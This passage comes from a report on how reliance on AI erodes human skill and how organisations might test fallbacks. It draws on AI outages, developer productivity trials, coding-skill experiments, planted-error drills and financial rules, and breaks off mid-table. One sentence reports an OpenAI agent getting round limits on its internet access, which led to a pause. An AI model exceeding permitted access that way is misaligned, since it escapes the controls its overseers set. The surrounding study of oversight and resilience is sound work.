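If the AI were switched off completely for a month, a detection rate that recovered within days would suggest that the doctors had only been paying less attention, whereas a slow recovery would look more like relearning. A centre could track the recovery without waiting for laboratory results by measuring the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes this measure, which comes from Norway's endoscopy registry.

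The remedy depends on the cause. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov want similar sessions for trainees. Separate measurement is sensible, since that is how the Polish researchers found the fall. But the Polish doctors were already doing almost half of their examinations without AI, far more than any clinic is likely to schedule as practice, and their results still got worse. If the fall was real and AI caused it, practice alone was not enough to prevent it. Doctors may also need to know their own unaided detection rate, so that they notice when it drops.

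## Software teams when AI services stop

Researchers set the dates on which the Polish endoscopists worked without AI, and counted what they found. In 2026 programmers lost their AI tools several times without warning, when a service broke down or a government restricted it. In some ways these interruptions were better tests than a drill, because they affected everyone who used the service and nobody could prepare. But hardly anyone measured how people worked during them, so most of the evidence is complaints, jokes and advice from consultants.

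### The outage of 2 June

On 2 June, Anthropic's Claude models failed for 5 hours and 44 minutes, from 06:04 to 11:49 UTC. Pingoru's *Elevated errors on multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notices, lists among the affected services the Claude website, the service through which other companies' software uses the models, and Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits programs on instruction. It was the middle of the night in California, but the failure disrupted most of the morning for programmers in Europe and the afternoon for those in India.

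Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, wrote that work around the world "ground to a temporary halt" and that people joked about having to write code again, but it gave no measurements. Its post mentions a 50% fall in developers' speed only as a hypothetical result that should worry a manager. Thoughtworks adds that such a fall might be a sign of poor documentation or poor training of new staff, so a team could do badly without AI for reasons other than lost skill.

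After a brief Claude outage on 24 February, a start-up founder claimed that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped 90%. NDTV reported the claim in *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*, but nobody seems to have measured productivity.

Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI*, a summary of a press report on other outages, is more informative. Many developers turned to work that didn't involve code until Claude came back. That is sensible in a short outage, but it means a drop in code output doesn't show whether they could have written the code themselves. Waiting is not a good fallback when a company's own product breaks and customers need a repair before the AI returns. None of these accounts covers how long such repairs took.

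Companies could have checked how well their programmers worked without AI. A code repository, the shared store for a team's programs, records when each change went in and when somebody later corrected it. A firm in Europe could have counted the changes its programmers finished and the faults they introduced that Tuesday morning, then compared them with the previous four Tuesday mornings. It would also have needed to know who kept coding and who answered email instead.

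Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in spring 2023. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared activity on the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy with activity in Austria, France and Spain, in the week before the ban and the week after it began. They found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output. According to the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT, which suggests that it may have been holding them back.

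That is a poor guide to 2026, because ChatGPT was only a few months old and programmers had not had time to hand much work over to it. But the method still works. It needs no cooperation from employers, and when an outage affects only one service or country, unaffected developers can serve as a comparison group.

### Switching to another AI

ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* recommends testing three kinds of fallback in advance: another model, a reduced service and a temporary return to manual work. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro that companies relying heavily on AI should be able to switch between models. As far as he knows, though, they can't transfer a conversation in progress, so a programmer halfway through a long job would have to explain it again to the new model.

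Thoughtworks is less sure that a second model is worth the effort. Two models give different results, so a company would have to keep testing its software with both. Thoughtworks suggests running the same model through a different hosting company, which avoids the extra testing but wouldn't help if the model itself were withdrawn.

A second supplier might not have helped on 3 September. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, all reported trouble between 6:23 and 7:45 a.m. Pacific time, and the last of them recovered at 10:05, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Anthropic blamed its infrastructure, OpenAI a routing error and xAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause.

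However, the companies are not fully independent of one another. Grok's owner apologised to its "compute partners", and ITPro reports that Anthropic rents all the capacity of one of the Grok owner's data centres. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, also had problems, which it blamed on the failures of Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A firm that used Claude directly and kept Cursor as its backup could have lost both.

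OpenAI's explanation doesn't support some users' suspicion that people rushed to ChatGPT when Claude and Grok failed and overloaded it. But a rush of new users could overload a popular backup AI as easily as callers could overload a mobile network in a blackout. The 340,000 reports in the newspaper's headline are complaints to Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, and don't measure lost work.

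Even a routine failover can lead to an outage. Before Microsoft 365 went down on 12 November, Microsoft had moved its Teams service onto the gateway that also served email. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the extra load, with almost 14% of the gateway servers already out of action, triggered a hidden bug. Microsoft's load tests had missed the bug because they mostly used less powerful machines. A company that tests its backup AI service with only five engineers could likewise miss faults that appear when the whole company switches to it.

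A cleaner test of substitution came on 12 June, when the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July, 19 days later by the count in McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026).

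*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) treats the suspension as a natural experiment because users had no choice about it. Claude Code normally records the model's name with each change, so the researchers could identify developers who were using Fable 5. They compared how often those developers had changes accepted into a project (merged) with the rate in a control group, assuming that the two rates would otherwise have moved together. They concluded that developers did not get more work done with higher-scoring models. Ordinary upgrades to a better model, with no interruption, led to the same result, although the comparison group for three of them had only 17 to 27 developers.

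So losing a stronger model seems to have reduced these developers' finished work only a little, at least as measured by merged changes. This is good news for anyone relying on a backup model, but many of these developers switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), that access to its other models would continue. The suspension tested whether one AI could replace another, and nobody had to write code by hand.

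Like other failover tests, a successful switch between AI models shows that the service can keep running, but a company could pass such a test every month while its programmers forgot how to debug.

OpenAI may have run a more interesting test on itself. The Press Trust of India reported in September that the company said it would pause training, evaluation and all tool use by its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access. Coding agents need tools to edit files and run programs, so if the pause is read broadly, OpenAI's own engineers would have lost their best agents. There seems to be no public account of how its staff worked during the pause. Less capable models were presumably still available, so this was probably another case of staff switching to other AI models.

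### Finding a substitute without permission

The November outage also showed that employees may find their own substitutes. For more than eight hours, people had trouble with email, calendars and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. CultureAI, a security firm, found that one in eleven Copilot users switched to another AI tool. ITPro's *Looking for workarounds* reports that 40% of those who switched used free accounts or tools that needed no account, and that one in three of this group entered personal data or sensitive business data.

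Those fractions multiply to about one Copilot user in 80, which is less alarming than any of them alone. A second firm, Harmonic Security, reported a 120% jump in Copilot users visiting free AI tools. A percentage rise means little without the starting number, and security firms benefit if the problem looks large. But both firms' figures suggest that some users looked for another tool, which isn't surprising when people have deadlines.

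The figures don't show what the other ten in eleven did. They may have written their own reports, waited or gone home. A manager who saw work still arriving could have been wrong to assume that staff were doing it by hand, because some of it might have come from another chatbot.

Switching to a different AI couldn't always solve the problem. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reports that the connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to Microsoft 365 also had problems, so someone might have had a working chatbot that couldn't reach the emails they wanted it to summarise. Because people had lost their email as well as their AI, the outage didn't clearly test whether they could manage if only the AI had stopped.

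### Developers who avoid working without AI

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has twice compared the same developers with and without AI. The first trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks that needed doing, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

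In one trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, but it is good evidence that these developers could do their jobs without AI at that time. It is also a reason to distrust developers' estimates of how much an outage slows them down.

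METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported in February on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR doesn't trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to risk having to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people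 off.

These refusals matter for reversible delegation because a fallback works only if people are willing to use it. METR offered to pay developers for work on projects they had chosen, and some still refused to do it without AI. Unlike METR, an employer can insist, but staff who hate working by hand may do it slowly, leave, or secretly use another chatbot.

The refusals are also evidence of how much longer the work takes by hand. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If that estimate is right, a team that had planned its week around such jobs would finish only a tenth of them by hand that week. The work might still meet the required standard, but the team couldn't go back to doing it by hand in any useful time unless it hired more people or dropped most of its plans.

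This doesn't prove that the developers have lost skill. The one who would need 20 hours evidently still expects to be able to do the job. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which suggests the work would be slower but still possible. AI may have become faster while the developers stayed the same. They may also be overestimating the difference AI makes, as the first group did.

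To detect lost skill, researchers would need to compare developers' unaided speed and accuracy with their own earlier results on similar work. Comparing tasks done with and without AI during the same period isn't enough, because the gap grows whether the AI improves or the developers get worse. The ten developers who took part in both METR experiments are a possible starting point, since METR recorded their unaided times in each. But their choice of tasks changed between the two, so simply comparing averages would be misleading.

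METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, to persuade reluctant developers to take part. It could also give everyone fixed tasks, so that people couldn't hold back the ones they dread. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would solve the same problem, but METR expects that more people would then refuse to join.

Fixed tasks would be the most useful of these for checking skill, because researchers could give the same people equally difficult tasks a year later. Higher pay would make METR's estimate of the speed-up more accurate, but developers' reluctance to work without AI is also useful information for an employer. Just as Google's teams declared in advance which services would fail a disaster test, developers could list the tasks they couldn't reasonably do without AI. Their company could then compare that list with the work it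 has promised customers it can continue during an outage.

### Learning a new library with AI

METR's first group had learned their projects before AI tools were very useful. Newer programmers may never learn the skill, as happened to the Finnish accountants who joined just as their software arrived. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week. None had used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for writing programs that do several things at once.

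Shen and Tamkin assigned 26 people to use an AI chat assistant and 26 to work without one. Both groups had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks, including writing a timer that keeps counting while other parts of a program run. The assistant used GPT-4o and could write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without using AI. They had to find errors, explain what code did and answer questions about the main ideas, but did not have to write code.

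The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, on a 27-point scale. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though it is nearer 15%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which may have been chance, but four people in the other group ran out of time on the second task.

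The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a team would need if its AI stopped and its program broke. People without AI had run into a median of three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned from fixing its errors.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
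|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

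The last row describes only two people, too few to base a training policy on. Participants also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The random assignment supports the overall difference between the groups, but not the differences between these habits.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and the participants did not need Trio for a job. A programmer who used it every day might catch up within weeks. But Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need less human involvement than a chat assistant, to harm learning more. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improved productivity and harmed understanding.

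If a company only asks its staff to switch off their AI for a drill, some may use another AI tool, and the drill won't measure how well they work without one. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, the researchers gave stricter warnings, and about 25% still did. They then moved to a different recruitment site and used screen recordings to check compliance. Employees may be more likely to follow the rules than anonymous online workers, but they also have more to lose from a bad score.

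In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), working programmers said that with AI they read less documentation, more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, and spent less time stepping through code with a debugger, a tool for running a program one line at a time. Yet they reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems independently, about as often as before. If these self-reports are accurate, a manager who counts fixed bugs would see no change, even though the programmers were getting less practice at tracing faults themselves.

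## Proposed drills for organisations that rely on AI

The AI outages of 2026 tested programmers by accident, and hardly anyone recorded the results. Several writers have proposed deliberate tests, in which an organisation either takes the AI away or leaves it on and makes it give wrong answers. Their examples are invented, and none of the writers reports results from an organisation that has tried the idea.

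### Planting mistakes in the AI's advice

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that testers secretly alter an AI system's advice to see whether the person using it notices. The paper defines over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Accepting a wrong answer doesn't prove over-reliance, because the person might have got the problem wrong without the AI.

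Their own demonstration has this difficulty. They took an exam question about a woman with shortness of breath and an unusual heart sound, and told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to give a false answer with a short, convincing explanation. It answered that she had a narrowed heart valve. The right answer is a hole between two chambers of the heart, which the model usually gives without that instruction. A medical student who accepts the false answer may trust the model too much, or may not know what the heart sound means, in which case a warning about trusting AI won't help. To tell which problem it is, the testers would also have to give the student similar questions without AI. Gan and Gan propose a way of measuring unaided checking skill that could serve as the baseline.

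Hunter and colleagues divide a drill into five steps. Testers choose a mistake, assess the risk, run the drill, check for harm and then correct any over-reliance they find.

The planted mistake must be subtle enough that people could miss it and serious enough to matter. Where accuracy matters most, a small error is enough. Where speed also matters, a quick and slightly wrong answer may be better than a slow and perfect one, so managers have to decide how large an error is unacceptable. If they can't, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting a range of mistakes, from subtle to obvious. The difficulty of the mistakes largely determines the score. A hospital could report that its doctors caught 95% of planted errors only because the errors were obvious, and it can compare this year's score with last year's only if the errors were equally hard to spot. Mistakes the system has actually made would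 probably work better than ones a model invents on request.

The main example is an AI assistant that drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails. Doctors can edit a draft or send it unchanged, and busy ones may not read it closely. In about one email in a thousand, the assistant would insert a small piece of wrong medical information. If a doctor pressed send without correcting the error, the email system would block the message and the doctor would learn at once what they had missed. Most of these emails aren't urgent, so the delay should do little harm, and doctors could suspend the drills when a patient needed an immediate answer.

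A doctor who sends 20 such emails a day for 200 days a year would meet about four planted mistakes. That is too few to judge one doctor, since a doctor who misses half of such mistakes still has a one in 16 chance of catching all four. A hospital with 100 of these doctors would have about 400 results a year, enough to estimate what share of mistakes they miss as a group. Blocking the emails would not fully protect patients, because a doctor who believed the false information might phone the patient instead.

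Drills during normal work give the most realistic results but are the most dangerous. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager secretly choose the timing to avoid emergencies. They think the risk is always too high in nuclear command and control, so drills there would have to take place in a separate training system. They also worry that staff will become anxious about being tricked, or will switch to AI tools that nobody monitors, as some Copilot users did when Microsoft's service failed. They recommend a warning for people who fail, then a training course if the problem continues. If many people fail, the organisation might redesign the work or, in an extreme case, remove the AI.

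Staff may also overcorrect and start rejecting good advice. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that patients can also die when a doctor dismisses a correct AI diagnosis, and they propose debriefings to prevent this. But their drill measures only whether doctors catch the planted mistakes, not how often they reject correct advice, so a doctor who ignored the AI completely would pass.

Laboratory evidence suggests such a drill would reveal many failures. *The Institutional Window* cites a 2023 study in which the share of correct ratings by inexperienced readers of medical scans fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, describe an experiment in which wrong advice made physicians less accurate at reading chest X-rays, whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A reliance drill may therefore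 partly measure a general habit of deferring to confident advice.

It is less clear that drills would cure the habit of following bad AI advice. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour. One group would work alone and another with AI advice. A third would have the same advice plus one or two unmarked questions with planted errors, followed by feedback. If the third group then followed less bad advice than the second without scoring worse overall, the drill would have worked for the rest of that hour, but the trial would not show whether the effect lasted longer.

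### A misleading fault report in a television control room

TV Tech's *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live*, a column by the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky, also plants wrong AI advice, but in an open exercise. A new engineer has 40 minutes to deal with an imaginary fault, either on paper or on off-air equipment. An AI-written report attributes the fault to the master clock that keeps the station's equipment in step, but the simulated clock readings are healthy and the first visible loss is further along the signal path.

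The trainee also gets an event log, a diagram of the signal's route and part of the station's runbook. They have to name three measurements that would tell the possible causes apart and say what they expect each to show. Harder decisions follow as the main system for playing programmes starts to fail. A backup is ready, but nobody has checked that it holds the current schedule. Later the picture returns, but nobody has confirmed that the captions and emergency alerts work.

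A senior engineer scores the trainee on the quality of their evidence, restraint, asking the right people for approval, and checking that everything is working again. A trainee who admits to not knowing the cause yet and keeps narrowing down the fault scores higher than one who confidently restarts a core device. This measures diagnosis better than checking whether the trainee guessed the cause, and it puts no broadcast at risk.

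The drill would miss over-reliance that comes from routine. A trainee given a polished report in an exercise will suspect a trap, but an engineer who has read 200 correct reports that year may not. Mixing good and misleading recommendations, as Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi suggest for training, would at least stop trainees from passing the drill by rejecting every report.

### Seventy-two hours without AI in a chemical plant

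An online proposal would require chemical plants to show that they can run for 72 hours without any AI, with errors inside agreed limits. In most of the documented cases, AI in these plants advises operators or adjusts settings on top of an ordinary control system, although in a field test by Yokogawa and JSR, an AI controlled part of a plant for 35 days. The separate safety systems that shut equipment down if the pressure or temperature gets too high would keep working. Operators would also still have their ordinary control computers, so their job would be easier than that of the Ukrainian crews who closed breakers by hand. They would lose the recommended settings, the summaries and the software that sorts important alarms from trivial ones.

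The plant would write down in advance when the AI must be switched off or limited to giving advice. The triggers would include corrupted sensor data, unstable behaviour after the AI changes a setting, and conditions close to an automatic shutdown. Operators could also take either step if they suspect something is wrong.

The console operator would have the authority to switch the AI off without waiting for a distant technical team. The shift supervisor would decide how long it stayed off, and security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision. This division is sensible because the person who first sees the trouble may be a junior employee on a night shift.

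The plant would also set a time limit for reaching safe manual control, such as 30 minutes to get the unit stable without AI, and test whether operators can meet it. It would then bring the AI back in stages. Engineers would first find the cause of the failure and check the data and the model. For a while after that, the AI would only make suggestions while the operators ran the unit themselves and compared their decisions with its advice. This last stage might be the most useful part of the proposal, since it gives operators practice and managers a direct comparison.

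The proposal illustrates this with a hypothetical exercise on a high-pressure distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. After three years of good service, the AI starts pushing the column too hard, and the operators switch it off. The alarm list becomes noisier, and newer staff are unsure what the normal settings are. People expected to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes much longer. No plant ran this exercise, and the delay is the author's prediction.

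The 72-hour limit covers six 12-hour shifts, so managers can't pass by putting their best crew on duty for an afternoon, as they could in the usual short drill. But the choice of 72 hours isn't explained, and some real interruptions have been much longer, such as the 19-day suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June. Where a unit can stop, working for three days without AI may also matter less than knowing when to shut down.

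Seventy-two hours of steady running could be too easy, like a reactor operator's quiet shifts, so the test should include a planned change, such as a different raw material or a higher output. If a manager announces the start of the drill, it doesn't test whether the crew would notice that the AI has gone wrong. Testers could fix this by starting with an hour of bad AI recommendations on a simulator and recording when the crew switches the AI off.

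### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby recommends a drill and also argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control", so a firm that relies on one should record itself as having no fallback. People count as a fallback only if there are enough of them, they can still do the work without AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability.

His scheme, written for financial firms, sorts each AI system by how much an important service depends on it and by what would happen without it. A system is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or supplier in an acceptable time, degradable if people or simpler software could carry on at a reduced level, and irreducible if nothing else could do the work. Critical systems in the irreducible group need the board's attention and a plan for leaving the supplier. For the other critical systems, the firm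 should rehearse the fallback regularly.

One of his invented examples is a chatbot that answers customers' first questions. The firm still has a contact centre that could take all the calls, so the chatbot is degradable. Managers may then see idle staff and cut the centre, which would make the chatbot irreducible without anyone changing the register. In another example, a firm replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then discards the old rules, so it immediately loses its fallback.

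The scheme would reveal that a fallback had disappeared only if somebody tested the fallback, and Shelby doesn't specify a test or say how many staff must take part, for how long and to what standard. He also wants firms to limit how inaccurate a system may become before it counts as failed, and to monitor it using sample cases with known answers. He admits that this is much harder when the model belongs to another company, which may change it without notice.

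### Reconstructing one decision

The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes a test of records. A team picks one recent case that an AI influenced and has a short time to reconstruct what happened in a form that an outsider can check. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. The AI can stay on throughout, unlike in the chemical proposal, which also uses 72 hours.

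The file has to include:

- what went into the system, what came out, and any changes a person made, all with times
- which version of the model was running, with its instructions and settings
- the main information behind the outcome and where it came from
- who was responsible for reviewing the case, and what they checked

In his example, a firm's AI gives a customer's safety complaint low priority. When an inquiry asks why, the firm can produce an ethics statement and an organisation chart but no record of the decision. A proof drill would have found the gap earlier and at little cost. The EU's AI Act also gives such drills some legal support, because it requires high-risk systems to record events automatically.

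Staff also need records to take work back from the AI. If the complaints software stopped, they would need to know which complaints it had already given low priority. But even a complete record can show that a named employee approved a decision without showing that the employee could have made it without the AI. The firm could test this by giving the original complaint to another member of staff, with the AI's answer removed, and comparing the two decisions. Someone outside the team should choose the case, because the team will be tempted to pick a straightforward one.

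### What the law requires

None of the main EU and UK rules explicitly requires a test of staff working without AI.

| Rules | When they apply | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Since January 2025 | Financial firms test continuity plans at least yearly, and have tested plans for leaving suppliers behind critical functions |
| UK operational resilience rules | In full since 2025 | Financial firms keep important services within their impact tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios |
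| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Companies design high-risk systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The same dates | Organisations using high-risk systems assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it |

DORA covers banks, insurers and investment firms, and Shelby notes that an AI system supporting a financial service falls under it like any other technology. Article 11, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a new test after a substantive change to systems that support critical functions. Under Article 28, a firm must be able to move a critical service to another supplier or bring it in-house. The firm could bring it in-house by running a different model on its own computers, so even a tested exit plan need not involve manual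 work.

The detailed standards the European Union adopted in March 2024 come closest to requiring an AI-off drill. Tests must challenge the assumptions behind a firm's plans and verify that staff can respond adequately. The scenarios must include a service whose quality has fallen to an unacceptable level, which is how Shelby expects AI to fail. Firms must also consider a supplier's insolvency and, where relevant, political risks in its home country. A European bank that used Anthropic's models in June faced such a political risk.

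The standards on continuity testing mention neither AI nor manual work. If a bank plans for staff to assess loans by hand when the AI fails, the standards arguably oblige it to check that they can. If it plans to switch to another model instead, it can test the switch without ever testing the staff.

The UK rules leave a similar choice. Shelby says the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, applies its resilience rules to AI as it does to other technology and doesn't intend to write special ones. As he describes them, the rules don't require a firm's evidence to come from people doing the work unaided.

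The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to the dates in the table. The December 2027 date applies to systems including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Articles 14 and 26.

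Article 14 also refers to people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output, so a company could sensibly use reliance drills to support its claim that people can oversee its product. But the article doesn't require a drill, and a person can know how to stop a system without being able to do its work. Gan and Gan similarly criticise oversight frameworks in general for defining roles and processes but assuming that the overseers stay capable.

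A regulator could narrow the gap without a new law. When a bank names manual work as its fallback, the regulator could ask for the result of one live exercise with the AI off, as part of the yearly tests the bank already has to do.

### Who has tried it

Some companies are trying to limit dependence on AI, but none of the reported efforts is a drill with measured results. According to Лубнина's *Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant about employers' fears for their younger staff, partners at Boston Consulting Group recommend days without AI and compare them to school tests without a calculator. In the firm's internal survey, nearly 90% of managers blamed declining skills on blind trust in AI's answers. Leaders at Dropbox have been on retreats without phones or laptops, and the company is considering memory exercises and puzzles for staff.

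A day without AI tests employees' skills only if someone assesses their work, as a teacher marks a calculator-free test. Otherwise, employees can answer email and leave the difficult work for the next morning, much as programmers did during the Claude outages. Puzzles are an even worse check, since doing well at them doesn't show that a person can still write a contract or trace a fault.

Hospitals have come closer to an AI-off drill by accident, because their computer drills may remove AI along with everything else. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage* describes a drill whose scenario cut all the organisation's internet connections, but the purpose was to prepare for a cyberattack. If a company has run an AI-off drill privately, outsiders would find it hard to learn about, especially if it went badly.

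### Cost and safety

A yearly 72-hour exercise would occupy less than 1% of a plant's year, but the chemical proposal gives no estimate of what it would cost. The bigger expense is probably the practice that people need in order to pass. *The Institutional Window* bases its estimates of that practice on a formula for h, the share of cases that people must work themselves:

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here π is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, φ is how fast people learn from working on such cases, and γ is how fast their skill fades when they leave the work to the AI. Suppose people learn ten times as fast as their skill fades. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, people have to work half of all cases themselves. If it is wrong in only 1%, they have to work 91% of all cases, because there are fewer mistakes to learn from.

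The formula assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. If they also learn by checking correct answers, as in an alternative version in the paper, they need less practice. Even so, a manager may reasonably fear that a failed drill will commit the firm to an expensive training programme, and may therefore avoid holding drills. That is a reason to decide beforehand which work needs a human fallback.

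Safety is a harder objection, because switching off an AI system does more harm the better the system is. If the benefit in the pooled colonoscopy trials is real, a clinic that sees 1,000 patients during a month without AI would leave about 80 of them with growths that doctors would have found with it. Few ethics committees would accept that just to test the staff.

Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi suggest having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, which is a safer way to get some of the same information. A radiologist could do this with every twentieth scan, and the patient would still get the benefit of both opinions. It would take the radiologist a few extra minutes for each of those scans. The results might be slightly inaccurate, since a doctor who knows that the AI will check the scan next may be less careful, or may try harder because the judgement is being scored.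 The method also doesn't suit continuous work like running a distillation column, where the operator's first decision changes what happens next, so a plant would do better to run its early tests on a simulator.

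## Whether a drill finds lost skill in time

Nobody has published the results of a drill with the AI turned off, so the best evidence on whether drills catch fading skill comes from older tests and from accidents. The table compares eleven of them.

| Case | What staff or systems lost | Warning | Length | Standard | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix's automated experiments | One software service, for a few users | Office hours only | 30 minutes in one example | Videos start as often as usual | The engineers, who had nothing to do |
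| Google's simulated earthquake | A data centre, then nearby offices | Part of a yearly event | Up to several days | None published | Staff with emergencies at home |
| Bae and colleagues' hospital exercise | Records and ordering | Two training sessions | About 80 minutes | Correct prescriptions and bills | A failed network, a normal number of patients |
| The ransomware attack Larsen and colleagues studied | Every computer system | None | About 4 days | None | How late the results reached doctors |
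| Casner and colleagues' 747 test | Automation in stages, then fault warnings | Pilots did not expect the faults | About 5 hours | Fixed limits, such as 300 feet of height | Help from a normal copilot |
| Ukraine's power distributors, 2015 | Remote control of substations | None | 3 to 6 hours until power returned | None | A second problem, such as a storm |
| The Dayton exercise, 1949 | Reflectors, daylight, low altitude | Little | One mission | Distance from the target | Which change caused the misses |
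| The missile officers' exams | Nothing | Monthly | About 30 questions a test | 90% to pass | Officers sharing answers |
| The Finnish accounting firm | Depreciation software | A planned change | Permanent | None | How skilled staff were beforehand |
| Budzyń and colleagues' colonoscopy study | AI, on some days | Doctors could see it was off | Three months | The doctors' own earlier rate | Why the rate fell |
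| The Claude outage of 2 June 2026 | One company's AI models | None | 5 hours 44 minutes | None | Whether programmers wrote code or did something else |

In these cases, people retained simple physical skills better than the thinking that goes with them. Ukrainian crews could still close a breaker, and the 747 pilots could still fly by hand. But the pilots lost track of their route without the navigation computer, and the Finnish accountants forgot that a step of their job existed. A drill in which staff only repeat a familiar action will probably make them seem more capable than they are.

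Most of the carefully scored tests were short, and performance during long interruptions was mostly not scored. The colonoscopy study had a standard and three months of results, but it was a research project that a clinic would not normally run.

The cases differ most in how badly people did. LeMay's crews missed Dayton by two miles, while staff at the German psychiatric hospital made only two minor copying errors when they went back to prescribing on paper. The jobs were very different, and so were the conditions, since LeMay had set out to shock his crews. Whether people are warned also matters, as the stall experiment with airline pilots showed.

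None of these cases shows how early a drill can catch a decline. Only the missile exams tested the same people every month, and some of those people were sharing the answers. A drill finds lost skill in time only if staff can still do the work throughout retraining. The accounting firm did not have that much time, and it was about two years before its accountants' skills were clearly improving.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

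Gan and Gan calculate how big that margin needs to be. They model an organisation that uses an automated checker and its own staff to find errors in its work. Each period, such as a month or a quarter, it decides how much work staff should still do by hand for practice and how much training to buy. It knows how fast skill fades (15% a period) and pays for every error it misses, so its managers aren't careless or complacent.

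The checker is down 20% of the time, mostly in long spells. If it works in one period, there is a 3% chance it will be down in the next. Once it is down, there is an 88% chance it will stay down for another period. Staff wrongly reject 5% of sound work.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
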